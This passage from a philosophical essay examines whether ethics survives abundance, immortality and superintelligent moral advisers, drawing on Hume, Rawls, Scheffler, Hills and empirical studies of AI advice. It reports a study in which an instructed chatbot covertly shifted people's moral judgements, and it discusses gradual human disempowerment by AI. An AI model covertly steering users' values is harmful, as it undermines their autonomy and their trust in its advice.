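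Hare's archangel is good partly because Hare describes him as having no weaknesses and thinking about what he ought to do. But Hare also held that anyone, however rational and well informed, can avoid the demands of morality by refusing to ask what they ought to do. An agent with all the archangel's knowledge could refuse too, and no fact about the two patients would make that refusal illogical.

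Suppose a hospital lets such an agent decide who gets the dose, and it chooses A because A's brother is on the hospital's board. If the agent is a moral agent, it has wronged B. If it isn't, the people who put it in charge have. Either way, B has a complaint that doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance.

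## Hume's golden age: ethics without scarcity or death

The doctor with one dose and two patients would have no dilemma if the hospital had a second dose. People who look forward to a singularity often expect it to supply enough of everything. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody in such a world would ever have thought of justice. If he was right, at least one part of ethics depends on scarcity.

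Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), explains justice as the solution to a practical problem:

1. People have goods of the mind, such as contentment, goods of the body, such as eyesight, and external possessions, such as grain. Nobody can steal a man's contentment. An attacker can blind him but can't see any better as a result. Grain is easy to steal and just as useful to the thief, and there is too little of it to satisfy everyone.
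2. People are generous, but mainly to their families and friends, so even a loving father may take a stranger's grain to feed his children.
3. People therefore fight over possessions and lose the benefits of living and working together.
4. Everyone gains if each person leaves other people's possessions alone on condition that they do the same. People learn this from experience and without promising anything, as two men in a boat learn to row in time.
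5. The ideas of justice and property come from this arrangement.

The arrangement would have no use if nature gave people everything they wanted, or if they cared as much about strangers as about themselves. Hume describes both possibilities in *Of Justice*, a section of the later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). In the first, the weather is so mild that nobody needs clothes, delicious food grows wild, and people spend their days on music, poetry and conversation. They have no reason to call anything their own, because anyone who loses something can take another just as good. In the second, goods are as scarce as they are now, but everyone shares them as a loving family would.

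Hume thinks real life already provides examples of both. People don't divide up the air, and married couples and close friends often stop caring which of them owns what. He adds that extreme want suspends justice too, since nobody blames the survivors of a shipwreck for grabbing whatever will keep them afloat, no matter who owns it.

Hume concludes that a world of plenty would have no need for what he calls the cautious, jealous virtue of justice, by which he mostly means respect for property. He doesn't think morality would end there, since he says "every other social virtue would flourish, and receive tenfold encrease". In the *Treatise*, he says that nobler virtues would take the place of justice.

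In the poets' golden age, which Hume cites in both books, the rivers flow with wine and milk, and people have never heard of greed or cruelty. Either the abundance or the kindness might make property unnecessary. But abundance alone wouldn't make anyone kinder, so a singularity that ended scarcity could leave people as spiteful as they are today.

Technology has also made Hume's first step outdated. A kidney is a good of the body, and a thief can profit from stealing one now that surgeons can transplant it. If implants could read and change people's thoughts, even contentment would no longer be safe. A singularity might therefore remove the need for rules about material goods such as grain but create a need for rules to protect bodies and minds.

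### Conflicts that plenty would not end

John Rawls turned Hume's idea into a list of conditions he called the circumstances of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, some of them concern the world. Resources are moderately scarce, with enough for everyone's basic needs but not for everyone's demands. People are roughly equal in ability, and each is vulnerable to the others if they combine. The remaining conditions concern people's minds. Their altruism is limited, they have different plans, and their knowledge and judgement are imperfect, so they would disagree about religion and morality even if they were perfectly unselfish.

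This makes it harder for a singularity to abolish justice, because people can be in conflict even when nothing is scarce. *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?* (Estlund, 2016) gives the example of two people who both want a bridge over a river but can't agree on how to build it. Neither is greedy, and they may have all the steel they want, but they still need a fair way to settle their disagreement.

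Estlund separates three questions that Hume's argument runs together: when people need rules of justice, when such rules would emerge, and when the standard of justice applies. He imagines several people who each have a parent dying painfully and too early. There is only one dose of medicine, which would cure any one of the parents. It isn't a moral fault in these people to want the dose badly, even though another parent will die without it. Suppose they are all so fair-minded that they draw lots without any law requiring it. They don't need a rule backed by punishment, but they are treating one another justly. Anyone who secretly marked the lots would be acting unjustly.

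This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks justice is only for selfish people. Estlund accepts that justice would not apply if nothing brought people into conflict. But that would require them to agree about everything that matters to them, which is far more than abundance could achieve.

A singularity would do more to undermine Rawls's condition that people are roughly equal in ability. In the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us regret mistreating them. He says we would have a duty to treat them gently but would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, and they would own only what we let them keep. Unaltered humans living beside a superintelligence might be in the same position. If Hume is right, the superintelligence could take everything they had without being unjust, though doing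 so would be inhumane.

That is hard to accept. A nurse who empties a paralysed man's bank account does him an injustice, and his inability to retaliate makes it seem worse. Estlund's distinction helps to explain where Hume goes wrong. The strong might never agree to a rule protecting the weak, because they would gain nothing from it. This may explain why no such rule would emerge, but it doesn't show that the weak would have no just complaint.

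### What would stay scarce

Hume's world of plenty has to satisfy even people's "most voracious appetites", and appetites grow. Abundant goods can also become scarce. *Of Justice* uses air and water as examples of goods too abundant to own, but *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* says that fresh air and clean water began to raise questions of fair distribution with the industrial revolution. Governments now argue about who may pollute how much.

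Some things would stay scarce even if machines could make any object for nothing. Only one runner can win a race, even if every runner can have a gold medal. Two sisters may both want to live in the house by the lake where their grandmother taught them to swim. A builder could copy the house exactly, but one sister would still be living in the copy. A father with four children and an hour before bedtime could have a machine read to three of them, but they may want him. Fairness matters in all these cases, though the methods vary. The runners need honest judges, and the sisters might take turns living in the original house.

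Love is scarce in a different way. If two men love the same woman, no division could be fair, because neither has a right to her. The choice is hers, and it would still be hers even if there were a thousand other women just like her.

Other duties have little to do with scarcity of any kind:

- A woman lets her husband believe that he is the father of her child. The family has everything it could want, but she is still deceiving him about something he cares about.
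- A man copies a friend's memories of her first marriage without asking. She still has the memories, so he hasn't deprived her of them, but he had no right to look.
- A host entertains his guests by playing a recording of his brother crying. The brother loses no property, and every guest may be as rich as he is.

Hume could account for most of these wrongs as failures of humanity or friendship. Promises are harder for him to explain, because he thinks unlimited benevolence would make them pointless. He asks why you would make a friend promise to help if she already wants your happiness as much as her own. But suppose a man who is frightened of a medical test asks a friend to come with him on Tuesday. If she cares equally about everyone, she will go to whoever needs her most that day, which may not be him. Her promise gives him a claim on her afternoon that her general kindness doesn't. So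 promises would be useful even among people with unlimited benevolence, and certainly among ordinary people who merely had plenty.

All these people can be hurt, even if only in their feelings, so the examples don't show what would happen to ethics if people had nothing to fear.

### Odysseus refuses to become immortal

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso has kept Odysseus on her island for seven years. She offers to make him immortal and ageless if he stays as her husband. He admits that his wife Penelope is less beautiful than Calypso and is mortal. But he wants to go home, and if a god wrecks his ship again on the way, he will endure it.

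The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum begins *Transcending Humanity* (1990) with Odysseus's choice to go home rather than become immortal. She asks why most readers are glad he does, since he gives up what people have always said they wanted. She answers that much of what we admire in human beings makes sense only for those who can lose something. A god whom no weapon can harm doesn't need courage in battle. Generosity has little point among beings who lack nothing and can never run out of what they give. Parents' love for their children would also change if no child could ever fall ill or die. Homer's gods have love affairs and quarrels, but they seem somewhat frivolous because so little is at stake.

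The example supports Nussbaum less than it appears to. An essay in *Political Theory on Death and Dying* says that Odysseus's love of what is his own seems to drive the choice that will eventually lead to his death. On this reading, he wants Ithaca and Penelope, and accepts death in order to have them. If Calypso had offered to make Penelope immortal too and send him home to her, it is hard to imagine him refusing.

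The immortal Calypso also suffers a loss in the story, because she loves Odysseus and has to let him go. Dickinson College Commentaries observes that he tells her what he prefers as gently as he can, and that Homer leaves us to imagine what she feels. She can be lonely even though she can't die, so Odysseus can treat her well or badly when he leaves. His gentleness would be pointless if an immortal couldn't be hurt.

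Nussbaum is right that some virtues need danger. Rawls, whom Estlund quotes, similarly wrote that without threats to life and limb there would be no occasion for physical courage. But Nussbaum's argument has the same weakness as Žižek's about obstacles, because people needn't regret losing the occasion for a virtue. Doctors and nurses risked their lives to care for people with smallpox, yet few people think that eradicating the disease in the 1970s made the world morally poorer.

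Estlund's account of justice suggests a more general reply. He argues that a standard that applies only in certain conditions can't be grounds for condemning those conditions, because that would mean favouring a situation to which the standard doesn't apply. So justice gives us no grounds for objecting to people having conflicting interests. By the same reasoning, it presumably would give us none for objecting if the conflicts ended. Nor would courage give us grounds for objecting to a lack of danger, though people might miss danger for other reasons.

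Some kinds of courage would exist even if people lived forever. A woman who told an old friend that he was treating his son badly would still risk the friendship.

### Whether valuing anything requires death

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler makes a broader claim than Nussbaum, that people can value things as they do only because they are going to die. The Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares this to Rawls's view that justice arises where goods are moderately scarce. In the comparison, valuing arises where people have some time but not too much.

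In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler argues that fearing death is reasonable, even though he thinks we need to die to stay confident that what we do is worthwhile. *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he finds this combination "strange and unsettling."

He gives three reasons, as Oskam and Buben (2026), in *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*, set them out:

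- A life has a shape because it has a beginning, a middle and an end. People know what to aim for at twenty or at sixty partly because they know roughly how long each stage lasts.
- Ideas such as harm, risk, safety and gain depend on the possibility of dying. Firefighting would mean little to someone who couldn't be killed.
- Limited time forces people to decide what matters most to them. With endless time, they could put everything off.

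Scheffler assumes that an immortal can't die in any circumstances. But as Oskam and Buben point out, most people who hope for much longer lives want only to stop death from being inevitable. Even if they never aged, they could still die in an accident, such as by drowning.

The difference matters for courage. If medicine had abolished ageing and disease, and each year carried a 1 in 2,000 risk of a fatal accident, people would live for another 2,000 years on average. A rescue with a 1% risk of death would then take twenty years off the rescuer's expected life, compared with six months for someone today who has fifty years left. The ageless rescuer would need more courage, or at least would be making a larger sacrifice, unless she had a copy of her mind stored somewhere safe.

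Oskam and Buben also defend lives that can never end. They borrow Timothy Chappell's comparison of a life to a rope whose many overlapping strands are projects. The order in which a person takes up her projects gives her life its shape. Death usually interrupts several projects rather than completing this shape, as when somebody dies halfway through learning Italian.

They answer the point about risk by saying that an immortal can lose everything except her life. If she lost someone's love through her own fault, she might regret it forever, whereas death ends a mortal's regrets. They suggest that the stakes might even be infinitely higher for her. That seems exaggerated, because she would also have forever to make amends or get over it. But their reply works as long as some losses would matter to her.

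Urgency can come from deadlines that have nothing to do with death. Oskam and Buben give the example that nobody can become the world's greatest hot-dog eater once the contests have stopped. More ordinarily, a daughter's school play is on Thursday evening however long her father lives, and he has to choose between it and whatever else is happening then. The Mises Institute's *Scarcity Time* cites the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe's point that a person with one body can do only one thing at a time.

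The same post adds that people who believe they are immortal still seem to value things. Scheffler could answer that most of them expect a very different life after death and know that this one will end. That is reasonable, but it makes his view depend on how people picture their future. Oskam and Buben point to his remark that the *recognition* of our mortality shapes our values. If recognition is what matters, an indestructible man who wrongly believed he could die might have much the same values as the rest of us.

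Even if Scheffler is right about valuing, ethics could still apply to immortals. If someone locked an immortal in a cell and tortured him, he might have no projects for the torturer to interrupt, but the pain would still be bad for him, and because he couldn't die, it might never stop. If anything, people would have stronger duties not to hurt a being that could suffer forever. For such duties not to apply, a being would have to be free of pain, attachments and wishes as well as death. A singularity might produce a superintelligence like that, but hardly anyone hopes to become one.

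Scheffler is better known for a different thought experiment, in which someone learns that she will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after her death. He thinks many people in her position would lose faith in what they were doing, and concludes that we depend more on other people's survival than on our own. Susan Wolf replies, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article, that people would be shaken at first but could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". Wolf seems right, at least about helping, because a neighbour who has fallen on the stairs needs help whether humanity is about to end or everyone is immortal.

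### Writers who expect such a world

Ray Kurzweil rejects the idea that death gives life meaning. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls death a tragedy and says people have explained it away as a good thing because they had no alternative. He thinks relationships and the creation of art and knowledge give life its meaning, and that death destroys them. His explanation of why people praise death is persuasive, but a comforting belief can still be true. Sarosiek complains that Kurzweil doesn't seriously ask whether life without death would be meaningful or "merely endless".

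Her complaint about fairness is harder to answer. In a heading in his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that "diligent people" will reach longevity escape velocity by around 2030. This is the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to a person's remaining life for every year that passes. Sarosiek expects that only a privileged few will have access to such treatments and to machines that extend the mind. If she is right, a severe shortage would come before abundance. Like the doctor with the single dose, whoever controlled the first treatments would have to decide who got them and who died waiting.

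In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom supposes that Kurzweil's hopes have been fulfilled and asks what people would do in what he calls a solved world, where technology has dealt with every practical problem. People would lose their jobs to machines, but much of what they do in their free time also has a practical purpose, which machines could achieve without them. A pill could keep a woman fit, a device could put Italian directly into her brain, and a robot might be better than she is at bringing up her children. Bostrom worries that her efforts would then seem pointless.

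He finds several things that could still make her life good. She could enjoy it, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. She could also take on artificial purposes, as people do when they play games. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a robot that carried it there would not help. Other purposes come from culture and from other people, since some traditions lose their point if a machine carries them on.

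Bostrom is mainly interested in purpose, but his question also applies to morality. In a solved world, soup kitchens would not need volunteers, and much of what good people do now would be unnecessary. Some moral acts, however, count only if a particular person performs them. If a man has cheated his brother, a machine cannot apologise in his place or forgive him on his brother's behalf. These acts would still be needed after every practical problem had been solved, as long as people could wrong one another.

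Eliezer Yudkowsky worries less about whether people would have anything to do than about whether what they did would make a difference. In a series of essays from 2008 and 2009 on what would make a good future enjoyable, he discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live in luxury while far more intelligent machines called Minds run everything important. He objects that the humans are no longer the main characters in their own story. He would prefer not to create minds like that if possible, at least at first.

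In *Free to Optimize*, one of these essays, he suggests that a superintelligence might help people without taking over by changing the background conditions of life, as if changing the laws of nature, and then leaving people to act within them. They could learn how the new world worked, make plans and live with the results. Their choices would have real consequences because nobody would step in each time to arrange a better outcome.

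This is an attractive compromise and might also keep people in practice at making moral decisions. But a choice has real consequences only if it can turn out badly, and sometimes the person harmed will be somebody else. Suppose a boy dares his friend to climb a cliff, and the friend falls and breaks his back. Yudkowsky would presumably want the superintelligence to make the worst injuries impossible, but it would still have to decide which others to allow. If it could have made the cliff safe and didn't, the injured boy's parents could fairly ask who had decided that other people's freedom was worth his pain, and whether anyone had consulted him.

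## The adviser who knows better: human choice alongside a superintelligence

In *Homo Deus*, Yuval Noah Harari imagines a voter whom Google knows better than she knows herself. He concludes that it would be foolhardy to leave the decision to her, and that elections will become obsolete once a system can represent her opinions better than she can. Žižek quotes the passage and describes how this might work. A demagogue can win her over in an evening, but the machine has a record of her past frustrations and can detect that her new enthusiasm clashes with her other opinions. On this argument, the machine doesn't have to be infallible to vote in her place, as long as it chooses better than she does on average.

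This voter is as ignorant, as easily tempted and as mortal as ever, so step 2 of the argument from human limits is false in her case. But she may still stop choosing, because her adviser chooses better than she does. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, Harari is happy to let algorithms drive cars, which he thinks might prevent 90% of traffic accidents. He thinks it's a bad idea to let them decide what people study, where they live, whom they marry and whom they vote for. Unlike the God Machine, the algorithm would only make recommendations, which people would be free to ignore. But he expects that people will often follow them, having learned from experience that the algorithm makes better choices.

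The voting example is less persuasive than it looks, because deciding how to vote can change what a person thinks. Suppose a voter talks to a neighbour the night before the election, learns that one party's plans would close his workshop, and changes her mind. If a machine were going to vote for her, she would have less reason to ask him, and the machine could only guess what she would have decided if she had. It would be much less worrying if the machine only told her which party she agreed with most often, and left her to consider her neighbour and cast the vote herself.

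### Doing right on someone else's word

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as easily as a map app finds restaurants. A man who can't decide whether a tasty steak is worth an animal's suffering types in his question and believes whatever answer he gets. Howell allows that the app's answers might be true, which sets aside the question, raised about the archangel, of whether such a judge would be sound. He still thinks something is wrong with relying on the app, although nobody minds relying on a map.

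How wrong it seems depends on what the man asks. If he wants to know how much cattle can suffer, he is asking about a fact, and Howell sees little to object to. Suppose instead that his parents want to know if they were good parents, and he asks a priest whether to lie to them. He believes in both honesty and honouring his parents, and he wants the priest to weigh the two for him. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, and more so if the man doesn't know which of his values the priest is using. The worst case is a man who adopts a value he has never held because someone tells him to. Harari's machine is like the priest in that it works from the voter's own opinions, but she can't see how it does so.

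Alison Hills, an Oxford philosopher, made the best-known case against moral deference in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and restated it in *Moral Testimony* (2013). She starts from Kant's two shopkeepers, who both give their customers the right change, one from duty and the other because honesty is good for business. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. Her argument runs as follows:

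1. An action has moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. The third shopkeeper doesn't grasp those reasons. He is going by what he was told.
3. So he does the right thing, and perhaps means well, but his action has no moral worth.

In her view, he lacks moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. In similar cases, she can also work out the answer from the reasons and the reasons from the answer. A shopkeeper who understood why he shouldn't short-change a child would also see why he shouldn't sell her a broken toy as new. Nobody can acquire these abilities just by hearing the right answer, any more than people can learn to swim from a description. A superintelligent adviser would give everybody access to a moral compass, but *Becoming One's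 Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's contrast between merely having such access and being one's own moral compass, as a virtuous person is.

Paulina Sliwa objects in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that this view ties understanding too closely to explanation and can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. A man who nursed his dying mother may know what to say to a friend in the same position but be unable to explain why.

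Step 3 also seems too harsh. Suppose a man apologizes to his brother because a wise friend has told him that he should. He doesn't see why he owes the apology, but he wants to do right and isn't acting out of fear or for gain. He surely deserves some credit, though he would deserve more if he saw what he had done to his brother.

Hills allows that some people should do as they are told. She discusses Peter, an example from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, so he ought to believe the women who point it out to him. Most people are like Peter on some issue. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2013) similarly argues that deferring to reliable moral testimony may be less than ideal without being bad or being worse than ignoring it.

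Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, goes further and argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this sometimes requires them to defer to a better judge. A doctor, for example, may have to decide when to stop treating patients who can no longer speak for themselves. If she decides rightly in 80 cases out of 100 and an adviser would in 95, fifteen more patients in every hundred suffer the wrong decision when she insists on her own judgement. It would be hard to justify this to their families by saying that she wanted to exercise her moral understanding.

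Enoch agrees that deference is "fishy", and in *Moral Deference* he traces this to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgements. Roughly speaking, we want people to respond to the particular thing that is wrong. A father should be upset that his son is frightened, which is different from being upset that his adviser classes what he did as wrong.

His defence of deference seems right for the doctor, but it has an awkward consequence. Among humans, a much better judge is only sometimes available, so people can defer whenever they should and still make most of their own decisions. If a superintelligence were always available and always better, the duty to defer would apply to nearly every decision that affected anyone else.

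### When deferring becomes a habit

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019), the Irish philosopher John Danaher distinguishes moral agents, who can act morally, from moral patients, whose interests matter whether or not they can. A baby is a moral patient, and most adults are both. Danaher argues that as machines do more for people, people will become less able and less willing to act as responsible agents, until they mainly receive the benefits of what machines do. This could happen even if the machines were neither hostile nor superintelligent. He thinks this loss of agency would be serious for liberal democracies, which assume that citizens can run their own lives and answer for what they do.

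One could object that losing a task is different from losing agency. Washing machines didn't make people passive, and a woman whose AI does her accounts has more time to visit her sister. People who receive care can also still act well or badly. A man who can't leave his hospital bed can be kind to the nurse or spiteful to the patient next to him. So Danaher's argument depends mostly on whether people would remain willing to make their own choices. If they got into the habit of asking an AI what to do, they might let it decide personal matters too, such as whether to visit a sister.

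In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), Shannon Vallor compares moral skills to those of craftsmen whom machines replaced. People learn patience and tact by practising them, and if technology removes the practice, they may lose the skills or never acquire them. One of her examples is robots that look after the sick and old. If a robot took over the care of the father who can't safely live alone, his daughter would sleep better, but she might never learn how to help a proud man into the bath without humiliating him.

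People with a perfect adviser would still need some moral judgement to tell a good adviser from a merely plausible one, and they couldn't leave that decision to the adviser. Losing the rest of that skill might not matter, just as it hardly matters today that few people can shoe a horse. Vallor herself calls the future of moral skill ambiguous, because technology could also help people develop it. For example, a robot that did the lifting and the laundry might leave the daughter with more patience for her father.

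Evidence from medicine suggests that relying on AI can erode at least some skills. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help detect precancerous growths in the bowel. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a very different skill from talking to the patient about it, so the finding may not apply to both.

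Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they couldn't function without human workers, artists, voters and officials. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has to keep them reasonably healthy and content. If AI did the work, the government would have less reason to. People would also have less influence over the economy and the culture, and a loss in one area would make it harder to resist losses in the others. This could happen through small steps that each seemed sensible, without any AI seizing power. Harari's voter would take one such step by letting the machine vote.

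One objection is that people with excellent advisers would see this coming and ask how to prevent it. They might also own the machines and live on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues stress competition, which weakens both answers. A company that keeps slow humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and owners depend on a state to protect their property. Still, governments have sometimes agreed to give up something profitable, such as the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and good advice would presumably make such agreements easier to reach.

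Even if the prediction came true, the result would be a political disaster rather than the end of ethics. Citizens who couldn't influence their government would be less responsible for what it did, but they would still have to decide whether to hide a neighbour from it.

### Reasons too long to follow

Some of the adviser's reasons might be beyond human understanding. In cosmology, an event horizon is a boundary beyond which nobody can observe what happens. Fly (2025), in *The Ethical Event Horizon*, proposes that every level of intelligence has a similar boundary for ethics. People can keep only about four items in mind at once, so they see the trolley problem as a snapshot, with five people on one track and one on the other. A superintelligence might trace the runaway trolley back through decades of budgets and maintenance schedules, and forward through its effects on institutions and public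 attitudes.

Fly suggests that human moral norms are simplifications that people need because they can't process everything. Hare held a similar view of intuitive principles. Fly admits several times that seeing more causes and effects may not amount to better ethical judgement.

His evidence that limited memory harms moral reasoning also needs careful interpretation. He cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which a load on working memory reduced utilitarian choices under time pressure from 92.77% to 70.08%. This change counts as a decline in moral reasoning only for someone who already thinks the utilitarian choice is right.

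Complicated reasons aren't always incomprehensible. No engineer can understand every part of an airliner, but a team of them can check it part by part, and "the company cut the maintenance budget" can be a good summary of a long chain of causes. Fly's boundary would matter most if a decision depended on balancing thousands of considerations and every summary left out something that could change the answer, because people could then only trust the adviser or refuse to.

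He finds a hopeful model in religion, because believers have long thought that God knows infinitely more than they do and have still held themselves responsible for their actions. The model is also troubling, because Abraham trusted God's judgement so completely that he was ready to kill his son.

### What people do with moral advice from AI

No one has a superintelligent adviser yet, but people already ask chatbots about their moral problems, and researchers have begun to study the advice. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They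 rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. An earlier study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *GPT as ethical advisor* (2024), found no significant difference in perceived value between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's. Its raters included business students and a panel of academics and clergy.

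The Decoder's headline goes further than the title of the paper by Dillion and colleagues, which refers to *perceived* expertise. The ratings show whose advice people liked, and people can like advice that is wrong. The ratings may also reflect how well the advice was written. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans without knowing which were which. In reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the AI's apparent superiority to its style and notes that the human answers came from undergraduates. Appiah writes much better than most undergraduates, so style explains less of why his advice was rated lower.

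In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether people follow moral advice because of the reasons given for it. In May 2023 they asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him. Some read an argument with the advice and others read the advice alone, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". The table gives the percentage who then said that pushing him was right.

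| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, verdict only | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% |

The advice made an enormous difference, almost regardless of the arguments given for it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a dilemma is unpleasant and that any advice offers an easy way to escape it. That may be right, but few people have much at stake in a question about pushing strangers off bridges. The daughter would probably not put her father in a care home because of one sentence from a chatbot.

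A conversation may have more lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to change their minds and four with one that wasn't. The persuasive chatbot made their judgements stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions. These shifts were large, between about 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later they had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. Their judgements didn't shift after talking to the other chatbot. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and didn't realise that one was trying to persuade them.

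The study is small, and the growth over two weeks is surprising enough that somebody should repeat it. The participants' views about punishment didn't change, and a rating on a scale doesn't show how anyone would behave. But if the result holds up, people can't rely on noticing when an adviser is steering them.

If an adviser with millions of users changed its moral advice, it could also change many more people's views at once than a village priest who changed his mind about lying. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

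None of these experiments tests whether moral advice from AI makes people worse at moral reasoning. To find out, researchers would have to let people use an adviser for months, take it away, and compare their reasoning about new problems with that of people who never had an adviser. The systems in the experiments are also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the results may underestimate how persuasive an adviser can be.

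### Verdicts or questions

How much choice an adviser would take away from people depends on how it gives advice. MedEthEx, an early program that advised doctors, was one of the simplest kind. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how a medical ethicist trained it with cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four duties applied: respecting the patient's choices, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She also said which response was right. The program searched for a rule that explained all her answers and used it to predict what she would advise in new cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so a doctor who followed it was deferring to one ethicist.

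A better program of this kind would work quickly and protect patients from a doctor's bad judgement. The doctor would still have obligations to them, and she would share responsibility for the result because she chose to rely on the program. But she would have little to deliberate about except whether to trust it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's remark that AI makes it easier to act as if one were more intelligent than to become more intelligent, and the program would likewise let the doctor act as if she were wise.

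The alternative is an adviser that gives reasons and asks questions. *Moral testimony* (Hills, 2019) distinguishes transmission, which passes on second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which helps a learner gain first-hand knowledge. An adviser that propagates knowledge might ask the daughter what her father is most afraid of, and whether she is thinking of his safety or her own peace of mind. She would still spend a week deciding, and by the end she would know the reasons for her decision and could use what she had learned when her mother-in-law fell ill. By Hills's standard, her decision could have full moral worth.

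The trolley experiment suggests that adding reasons to a verdict isn't enough, because people may accept the verdict and skip the reasons. The adviser would do better to wait until the daughter had her own answer before offering one. Even then, it could steer her with its questions. If it asked every day about the stairs and never about the garden, she might choose the care home and believe nobody had advised her to.

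She could partly protect herself by asking for the case against what she was inclined to do, or by having the story told from her father's side. The second precaution matters with current systems. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four of them on everyday quarrels from an internet forum and found that their verdicts were highly sensitive to changes in point of view.

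Questions also take time, and people who work out their own answers will sometimes get them wrong. When a doctor has two minutes and the patient can't speak, she should probably take the adviser's verdict and ask for the reasons afterwards. When there is more time, the adviser could supervise moral decisions the way a senior surgeon supervises a trainee. The senior surgeon watches the trainee operate and takes over if something goes badly wrong, so the trainee can learn while patients are protected from her worst mistakes. The adviser would similarly stay silent about small errors and speak up about grave ones. The trainee still performs the operation and is responsible for it, although less so than if she were alone.

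Surgical trainees eventually learn to operate without a senior surgeon, but people advised by a superintelligence would never catch up with it, so there would always be a reason for it to stay involved. If they wanted to make some decisions without it, they would have to accept that this would sometimes leave other people worse off, and those people should have a say in which decisions are made this way.
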